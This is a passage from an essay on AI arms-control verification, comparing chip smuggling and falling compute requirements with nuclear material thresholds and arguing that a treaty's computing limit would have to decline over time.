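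Smuggling supports Horowitz and Kahn's claim that governments cannot fully withhold chips. It does not show that export controls are useless, since a few American companies still own most of the world's AI computing capacity. A treaty against secret AI development would have to meet a stricter standard than export controls, because even the 290,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's low estimate of smuggling would almost fill three sites of 100,000 each, if one buyer could gather them.

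### A threshold that keeps moving

A bomb needs roughly as much material today as it did in 1945. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, not far below the IAEA's significant quantity. Centrifuges have made enrichment plants much smaller, but the amount of material needed for a chain reaction depends mainly on nuclear physics.

The amount of hardware needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms halve the computing needed to train an equally good language model about every 8 months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. Over that range, the computing needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Chips also become 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so the power needed falls by a factor of 2.9 to 8.5 a year.

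The cost of running a finished model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Cost also reflects competition and chip prices, so the amount of hardware needed may not have fallen as quickly.

Better algorithms reduce the benefit of chips' short useful life. At the current rate of improvement, a five-year-old chip uses about ten times as much power as a new one for the same work, but its owner can do more with it every year as algorithms improve. A hidden stockpile would fall behind the newest data centers, yet it would become able to train models that were once beyond it.

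The counterargument is that the most capable systems still need the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six. It also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months. Decentralized training has not replaced these sites. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralized run reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of the leading models.

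The importance of each trend depends on what an agreement forbids. If it aims to stop a country from secretly overtaking everyone else, the growth of the largest sites helps inspectors, because a secret project would have to keep up. If it aims to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, a secret project only has to reach a fixed level, which takes less hardware every year. An agreement that stopped the leading developers from building larger models would make the second problem more important, because a secret project would no longer have to match their growth. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore argue that an agreement would have to lower its computing limit over time, and they suggest studying whether restrictions on research could slow that process.
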